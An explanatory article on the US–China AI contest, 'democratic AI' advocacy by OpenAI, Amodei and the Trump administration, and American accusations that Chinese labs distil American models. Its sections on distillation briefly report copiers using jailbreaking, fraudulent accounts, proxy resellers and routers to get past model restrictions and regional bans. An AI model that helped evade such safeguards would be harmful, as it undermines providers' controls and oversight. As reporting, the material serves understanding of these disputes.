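# The US–China AI contest, "democratic AI" and the charge that Chinese labs copy American models

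## The companies, the models and the meaning of distillation

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading general-purpose AI systems. American officials and AI companies describe the rivalry between the two countries as a contest between democratic and authoritarian systems, and OpenAI calls its own side "democratic AI". Since 2025, American officials and companies have also argued that Chinese companies keep pace partly by training their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. Chinese officials reply that distillation is a standard method. Some Western critics reject the idea of a race altogether, and others accept that copying happens but doubt that it explains much of China's progress.

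### Models, access and weights

A large language model produces text by predicting what should come next, one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the models that qualify change quickly. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner 2026), given in April 2026, lists four examples: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude 4.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. By December the first three had successors. (Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) In this field, a lab is a company or company division that develops such models.

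Most people use frontier models through a chat window. Businesses and programmers usually pay for an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send requests to the provider's computers and receive replies. API customers see the model's text but not its weights. American companies count copying in exchanges, each made up of one request and its reply. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens on its maker's own API.

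Open-weight models work differently, because anyone can download the weights and run them. In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code needed to reproduce or study the work. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Downloadable models can also be large. GLM-5.2, whose prices are given above, has 744 billion parameters. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and a user with enough computing power can train the model further. This can remove its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.

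### Three stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a body of text that Toner puts at several trillion words for frontier models. Each wrong prediction shifts the weights slightly. A pretrained model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of computer code, but it continues documents more readily than it answers questions.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model example requests with the answers it should produce, and the model learns to imitate those answers. People write some of these examples carefully, and other models write many of the rest.

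In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from human raters, a second AI model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers use this stage to teach models to write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes the final answer.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer asks the teacher how long a train journey from 9:40 to 12:15 takes. The teacher replies that 9:40 to noon is two hours and twenty minutes, and that adding the remaining fifteen minutes gives two hours and thirty-five minutes. The developer stores the question and answer as a pair. During supervised fine-tuning, the training software gives the student the question and slightly adjusts its weights to make each token of the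 stored answer more likely. One pair changes almost nothing, but many thousands of them, on well-chosen problems, can teach the student to set out its working in the same way on questions the teacher never saw.

A real case looks much the same. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

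The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests, attributed by the company to DeepSeek, for Claude to grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could guide another model's training. Other requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Neither kind of request gives the student's developer the teacher's weights, which Toner estimates take up several terabytes for today's leading models. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal an entire model, but it can let a developer speed up or skip parts of the work.

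Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition, as a way of transferring what a large model had learned into a smaller one. Labs still routinely distil their own models for this purpose. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash series, which the company distils from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate". Academics also distil commercial models for research, and the providers mostly do not object as long as nobody is building a competitor.

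The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with the company's products, except under a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* rule out using its services to train competing models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar ban. OpenAI's agreement also assigns ownership of the output to the customer, so its restriction rests on the customer's promise about use, not on a claim to own the text. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. The neutral term for distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use is unauthorised distillation, but the accusers use harsher language, as when Anthropic writes of "attacks" and of capabilities "illicitly" extracted.

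Anthropic goes further than its contract clause and does not sell Claude in China, citing national security. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned by companies based in China, wherever it operates, and gave distillation as one of the reasons. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* reports a statement in which the company describes itself as the only frontier developer with such an ownership rule. Chinese users can still turn to a proxy service, an intermediary that resells access to Claude and hides who is using it.

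### The companies

Four American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The first three have publicly accused Chinese firms of distillation. All four sell access to their strongest models, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute as well as any security concerns.

The Chinese field is more crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sets three American frontier companies against a changing cast of dozens in China. Eight of those come up repeatedly in the argument over copying and state use:

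| Company | Model family | Background |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Beijing start-up |
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud computing group |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai start-up |
| Zhipu, also Z.ai | GLM | Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Step | Shanghai start-up |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Maker of phones and electric cars |
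| SenseTime | SenseNova | Long known for facial recognition |

Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight. Lambert's lecture lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the main open families, and Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* includes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. American companies have released open-weight models too. Meta's Llama models were the leading open family before DeepSeek rose, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025.

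### Chip export controls

Training a frontier model and running it for millions of customers both take very large numbers of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs many of the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs most of the plants that can make them. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips, and of the equipment for making them, to China. The US government introduced the main set of controls in October 2022 and has revised it several times since. It also pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch firm ASML from shipping its most advanced chip-making machines to Chinese customers.

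Distillation matters to these controls because a Chinese developer who collects answers from an American model benefits from computing that the controls would have made hard to do in China. AsiaOne reports that distillation could therefore weaken the controls, but that it does not remove the need for advanced chips.

### Main events since January 2025

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases the weights of R1, a reasoning model; in the market shock that follows, by Gul's figure, US technology stocks lose $1 trillion.
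- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2 and Zhipu releases GLM-4.5, both open-weight.
- 4 September 2025: Anthropic bars companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.
- 22 April 2026: The Senate Judiciary Committee holds a hearing under the title "Stealth Stealing", with distillation among its subjects.
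- June 2026: Zhipu's GLM-5.2 takes first place among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index.
- July 2026: US Commerce Department officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu; Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- September 2026: US authorities publicly accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.
- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
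- 16 November 2026: Washington announces further limits on China's access to advanced chips, two days before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

### Where the best models stand

American models lead at the end of 2026. The most widely quoted comparison is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their makers. The index combines nine evaluations, with equal weight for office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported the early December scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

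That capability gap, the distance between the best American and the best Chinese models, looks far wider than it did a few weeks earlier. On 9 October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Part of the difference comes from how the gap is measured. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, with 60 percent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are not public. The change of version increased the best open-weight model's distance from the leader from 3 points to 12. Since then new American releases have raised the top score from 58 to 65, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has gained one point. 祁 considers the new test fairer because it puts more weight on long, independent work and less on answering questions.

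Kimi's results are also uneven. When the new index launched, Kimi scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the two coding tests, higher than any American model. It scored 34 percent on a set of scientific research tasks, where the leader scored 63, and 37 percent on HLE-Diamond, a collection of very hard academic questions, where the leader scored 68.

The gap is smaller in time than one might expect from the scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) used a companion index that keeps one scale across years to find when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the scores of today's leading open-weight models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. By the same method, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was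 177 days behind, so Chinese models lead among those anyone can download. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private, in which case the true lag is longer.

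## The case for American-led democratic AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration all want the United States to keep its lead in AI, but for different reasons. OpenAI argues that the leading country will spread its political values along with its technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects advanced AI to determine which countries hold military power, and he wants democracies to have it first. The administration speaks mainly of American strength. Each reason justifies somewhat different policies.

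### How OpenAI came to speak of "democratic AI"

In July 2024 the Washington Post published an article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on who will control the future of AI. Altman argued that either the United States and its allies will build AI that spreads its benefits widely, or "nations or movements that don't share our values" will use it to entrench themselves, with "no third option". He predicted that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) lists his four requests: stronger security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms.

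Altman credited the American lead to a political system that leaves companies and academics free to research and build. He wrote that leadership is "about exporting the values that the technology upholds", but he also wanted to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue" on safety. One model he offered was ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. The US government set it up in 1998, and it is now an independent non-profit.

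The article contains no definition of democratic AI. OpenAI supplied one on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's inauguration. In its *Economic Blueprint*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that AI is "too powerful to be led and shaped by autocrats" and listed the values that should shape it instead:

- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, so long as they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for it when they do not;
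- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens, or threaten or coerce other states.

OpenAI has repeated this list in later documents with little change, so it is the closest the phrase has to a fixed meaning. The list covers markets, personal freedom and limits on the state, but not elections or a public say over what AI companies build. In May 2025, however, the company wrote of exploring "global democratic input to shape AI".

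In March 2025, Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, gave "democratic AI" a named opponent in a fifteen-page submission to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wanted American-led AI to "prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek had released R1 two months before. Lehane rated the model as at best level with several American ones, but took it as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

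Lehane credited China with four advantages. An authoritarian state can marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly. Through the Belt and Road programme of overseas construction, it can pressure countries that need the funds to adopt its AI. American state laws bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones. Chinese developers would also probably train on copyrighted work whatever other countries' laws required. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" as well, without giving a source for either claim.

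In May 2025 the phrase became part of a commercial offer, OpenAI for Countries. The company would help governments build data centres at home, provide their citizens with a localised ChatGPT and help raise a national start-up fund. Partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank, and so in what OpenAI (2025) called "continued US-led AI leadership". Lehane told Axios, in *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), that the world would "have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic [AI]". In a companion paper on security, OpenAI described its aim as a broad coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". That is narrower than the January list, because a French or Japanese company could satisfy all three principles on the list but could not supply American-built systems.

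OpenAI put more emphasis on cooperation in its 2026 statements, although it also wrote to Congress in February about distillation by Chinese labs. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed "Democratization" first among five principles. Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* that Altman returned in July to the contest between democracies and authoritarians.

OpenAI made several diplomatic statements in September. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) carries a Gizmodo report on the company's call for Washington to lead work on "global technical standards for frontier AI", including standards for AI that improves itself. A day later, Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* that an executive saw communication between the two countries as a "starting place". On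 23 September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards and called any level of catastrophic AI risk unacceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

In October Altman told POLITICO that he wanted America to lead but opposed an arrangement that benefited only Americans, according to Huxiu's Chinese digest of the interview, *Sam Altman专访* (2026). All this is closer in tone to the 2024 article than to the March 2025 submission, in which Lehane did not propose dialogue with China.

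### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei starts from a bleaker view of the technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's benefits, he saw "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy". He thought better surveillance and propaganda might well help autocrats more than democracies. Democracies would therefore have to work deliberately to gain an advantage, and he proposed an "entente strategy" for doing so.

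In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, expand quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with any country that supported it, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year of the Soviet collapse, and thought it very hard to achieve.

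DeepSeek's R1 prompted Amodei to write a second essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He argued that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

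Amodei wrote in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI: "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." He also did not treat DeepSeek as an enemy. Lehane called the company state-controlled, while Amodei saw "smart, curious researchers" beholden to an authoritarian government.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including Anthropic, fourth. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He argued that they should use AI for national defence in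 every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which for him rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

The June 2026 version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes such restraint a condition of membership. Amodei would admit countries that reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it, starting with democracies and ideally expanding to the whole world.

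### The government's version

Trump signed the first AI order of his second term, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January 2025. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human well-being. It does not use the word "democracy". Lehane quoted this policy at the start of OpenAI's March submission, then argued for democratic AI.

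The order called for a plan within 180 days. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) appeared in July and begins with "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It argues that the United States must win this race, as it won the space race, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* quotes a statement in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

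Political freedom has a place in this version. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said at the launch that the country must win the race while taking care to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI", according to the law firm Katten's summary, *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Sacks wanted the country to win so that it would remain "the leading economic and military power", and he treated freedom as a condition on how to win. The administration has since taken a larger role in overseeing AI through an executive order, which Amodei welcomed in June 2026 as an incremental step.

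People who want to lead in AI for the sake of democracy can support the same policies for years as others who want to lead for the sake of dominance, but their goals differ. If a European lab built the world's best model under democratic law, Amodei's coalition would still be ahead, but the United States would have lost the dominance that Trump's order requires. If an American government used the best models to watch its own citizens, American dominance would be intact, but the effort would have failed by Amodei's standard and by OpenAI's third principle. OpenAI's position is between the two, because its principles are open to any country but its coalition is for American products.

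### The argument in four steps

None of the speakers sets the whole case out as a formal argument. Put together from their documents, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI gives the country that leads in it decisive economic and military power.
2. The leader sets the standards that other countries adopt.
3. An American lead favours free societies, and a Chinese lead favours authoritarian ones.
4. Therefore the United States and its allies should protect the lead.

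Amodei gives the fullest support for the opening premise. He imagines a data centre whose AI does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to making drones, ten million to weapons research, and so on. A country three years behind, he suggests, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. For present-day evidence, he cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says showed how AI could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. This is good evidence that frontier models matter to national security, but the claim that they could bring decisive power is a forecast, which Amodei states conditionally.

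By the measure given earlier, the best downloadable Chinese model trails the best public American one by about three months. A lead that short could decide the contest only if it grew. Amodei sees a risk, though not a certainty, that the leading country will pull further ahead because each generation of AI helps to design the next.

He also answers two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons might deter a country with superior AI. He replies that a powerful enough AI might locate nuclear submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He says he is unsure whether deterrence would fail, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on it. The second objection is that drones and cyberdefences might hold off an attack. He replies that only a country with comparable AI could build them in the necessary quantity and quality.

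The second premise rests on history. Altman thinks the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades. In OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), Lehane says the United States and Europe spread democratic values by building the world's financial "rails" together. He cites Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, as a Chinese precedent.

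These cases show that early builders gain influence. They are weaker evidence that the builders' values spread with their equipment, and Amodei himself gives two examples that point the other way. American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China, but it did not. Many people expected the internet to favour democracy, but he now thinks it plausible that it favours authoritarian rule.

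The White House argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. The size of that ecosystem depends on how many people and firms build on the country's systems, so the country with the best model may not have the largest one. A lab that gives away a slightly weaker model may gain more users than one that sells a better model, and Chinese models currently lead among those that anyone can download. Altman and Lehane both recognized this and wanted developers abroad to have access to open American models.

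The third premise makes one claim about China and another about the United States. On China, Amodei points to what the state already does, including its use of AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. He argues that repression could get worse because autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove that check. Lehane worries about the Chinese state's reach abroad, because Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data and the Communist Party could compel the company to alter its models to cause harm.

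The American half of the case is weaker. Altman points to a political system that has allowed private companies to innovate. That helps explain the American lead but does not show how a government would use it. Amodei notes that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those safeguards, and he adds that some of them are already eroding in some democracies. His support for an American lead therefore depends on new limits at home.

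The democratic version of the case depends most on this premise. The first two would support a lead by any country equally well, including China. Only the third gives people outside the United States a reason to prefer an American lead. The dominance version doesn't need it, because a government that puts its own country's power first needs only the claim that AI confers power. This makes the dominance argument simpler but much less persuasive abroad.

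The argument also assumes that a government can protect a lead. Amodei thinks chips make this possible. He wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years.

### What each asked of government

The documents that make this case also contain long lists of requests. The table compares the main requests with what the Trump administration ordered in 2025. The government's *AI Action Plan* page lists the titles of the July orders.

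| | OpenAI | Amodei | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI companies | Voluntary federal partnership, with relief from state laws on frontier models | Compulsory outside testing of the largest models, with federal power to block a release | Agencies to revise or rescind measures under the previous administration's AI order |
| Trade | Wide exports to countries that commit to democratic AI; strict controls on China | Free trade in chips inside the coalition; none for adversaries | Promotion of exports of the American "technology stack" |
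| Construction | Tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees, faster permits | AI companies to absorb the rises in energy prices they cause | Faster federal permits for data centres |
| Government's own use | Faster purchasing; custom models trained on classified data | AI for defence and intelligence; a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home | An order against "woke AI" in federal agencies |

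OpenAI made its request about state laws because state legislators had, by Lehane's count, already introduced 781 AI bills in 2025. He warned that differing state rules would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones largely unaffected. The *Economic Blueprint* makes a similar point with Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every car with a flag. OpenAI blamed such rules for stunting Britain's early car industry.

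On exports, Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, a Biden administration measure that sorted countries by their access to advanced chips, but change which countries belonged in each. The first tier would include countries that commit to democratic AI by using it to promote more freedom for their citizens. The second would include countries with a record of letting controlled chips or American technology leak to China. The third would include China and a few aligned countries, which would have no access to "democratic AI systems". He also wanted Washington to abolish national caps on computing power and coordinate bans on Huawei chips.

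Lehane's argument about copyright tied the contest with China most closely to a domestic dispute. American courts allow some unlicensed uses of protected work as fair use, and AI companies rely on this when they train on books and articles. Lehane called applying fair use to AI "a matter of national security". He wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He asked the government to weigh in on lawsuits where it thought basic principles were at risk, to open more of its own data, and to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American firms.

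The longest list of proposals concerned construction. Lehane proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, which can take ten years or more to build, and special economic zones with exemptions from environmental review. In June 2025 OpenAI also proposed an American AI Leadership Reserve, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, to secure computing power under long-term contracts. Lehane also wanted faster security approval of commercial AI tools for the government's own use. Approval takes federal agencies 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector.

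Several of Amodei's requests would restrain the government he wants to arm. He would stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private brokers. He argues that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He would also put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislators as well as commanders, perhaps by giving judges an off switch.

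OpenAI and Anthropic have diverged on chip controls. In March 2025 Lehane supported the existing controls on China and suggested extending them to more types of chip. Amodei went further in January 2026 and opposed selling China any chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He dismissed the argument that America wins by spreading its technology, and compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. In June he backed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls. Altman now doubts that hardware controls are enough. Huxiu reports that he argued in the October interview that blocking the movement of chips does not solve the long-term geopolitical problem, because a model's weights can travel over a network.

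## The case that copying threatens the American lead

Amodei's plan for keeping the American lead relies mainly on restricting chips, which a government can stop at a border. A lab that distils an American model needs only the model's answers, which American companies sell online. Toner told senators that these companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Since February 2026, OpenAI, the White House and members of Congress have argued that Chinese labs abuse this access and that this hurts the American lead.

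### OpenAI's letter to the House committee

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a letter complaining about copying. Its title, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", used the company's established phrase. Lehane had not included copying among China's advantages in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House, although the company already suspected it was happening. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising its concerns about copying privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, and opened an inquiry with Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission.

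In the letter OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. It referred to accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" and said these employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the Reuters report carried by The News. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief by the Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), lists two of these ways: unauthorised resellers and third-party routers, which pass requests on to OpenAI from elsewhere.

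OpenAI also described a change in technique. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes the company on "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Besides collecting answers, the copiers were now using OpenAI's models to filter their training data and to rate a student model's attempts in place of human raters. OpenAI reported seeing behaviour from several large Chinese developers, some university laboratories and Russia that was consistent with unauthorised distillation.

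The words "consistent with" matter because OpenAI can see requests but has to infer their purpose. Semafor reports that the company uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. A business might also score responses just to decide whether to buy a chatbot.

OpenAI asked the government to work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". A ban on distillation would not have suited the company, which lets some customers distil its models. It has a commercial interest in the complaint, since it charges for its best models and DeepSeek gives its models away.

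### The hearing of 16 April

Two months later the committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that Chinese labs lack the chips to develop such models on their own and so "prefer to simply steal them", Asia Times reports. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had "all verified that this is happening". Those three companies are also the accusers, so their confirmation is not independent.

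Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gave the fullest version of the charge. He testified that China is short of capital, talent and chips, so its companies increasingly compete by illegitimate means, often with the Communist Party's support. His testimony covers distillation, the theft of trade secrets and model weights, and the deliberate corruption of American training data.

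The evidence for these examples varies widely. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages, and Mahmood links the thefts to a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers. The distillation examples concern companies and university laboratories, and no court has ruled on them. Ding's conviction is good evidence that China benefits from espionage, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained on ChatGPT's answers.

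Mahmood also infers copying from the steady gap between Chinese and American models. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood thinks independent innovation is "highly unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern", whereas a lab that copied each new American model would stay a few months behind. But a lab that learned from published American research, or bought slightly older chips, could also lag by a steady interval. The testimony is also inconsistent about how much copying matters. Mahmood describes Chinese AI development as "largely founded on" the distillation of American models, but then concedes that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds it up.

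### The White House memorandum

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (wording requests to get past a model's restrictions). The memorandum named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Kratsios attributed the finding to government information that he did not publish, so outsiders cannot tell how much it adds to what American AI companies had already reported.

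His complaint was that the campaigns exploit "American expertise and innovation", which fits the administration's argument from national strength better than OpenAI's argument from democracy. He also attacked the reputation Chinese labs have earned by giving models away. The Decoder quotes him as writing that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" derived from malicious exploitation. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes, however, that he recognised legitimate uses of distillation, including in making open-weight models.

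Kratsios conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they let foreign companies release much cheaper products that seem to match American ones on "select benchmarks". If he is right, the narrowing gap in test scores partly overstates what Chinese models can do, and the American lead is larger than it looks. He also predicted that copying would become less reliable as American defences improved, and warned labs that build on "such fragile foundations" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). On his account, copying threatens the lead less than Mahmood suggested a week earlier, because it produces weaker models and is getting harder to do.

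The memorandum committed the government to four things:

- sharing intelligence with American AI companies about who is copying and how;
- helping the companies coordinate with one another;
- developing best practices for detection and defence with them;
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) found these measures reasonable but weak, and compared them to those that had failed to stop twenty years of Chinese intellectual property theft. A presidential memorandum in June went a little further, directing senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the National Security Agency, to work with companies on protocols against the theft and copying of advanced models (Government Executive, 2026).

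### Avoiding the cost of research

Officials, companies and analysts make four separate arguments about the harm from copying. The simplest is economic. Anthropic wrote in February that distillation can give a competitor powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Mahmood adds that many frontier developers use most of their computing power for research and experiments. A company that pays for many failed experiments has to recover the money from its customers. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers can skip some of those experiments and charge less, and the first company may then earn too little to pay for its next model. In a March paper, IAPS warned that copying could weaken "the commercial incentives underpinning frontier AI investment", and governments grant patents to protect similar incentives.

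If cheap Chinese models were ruining American labs, investors would probably notice. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices changed around two Chinese releases, from the close on the first day of a short window to the close on the last. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but investors reacted several days later, so the window runs from 24 to 27 January. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, it runs from 15 to 17 July. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares on either occasion, so for July Taboga used futures that let traders bet on the two companies before they went public. These futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, often in small volumes, and are a rougher guide than share prices.

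| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI futures | No figure | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | No figure | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No figure | −35.1% |

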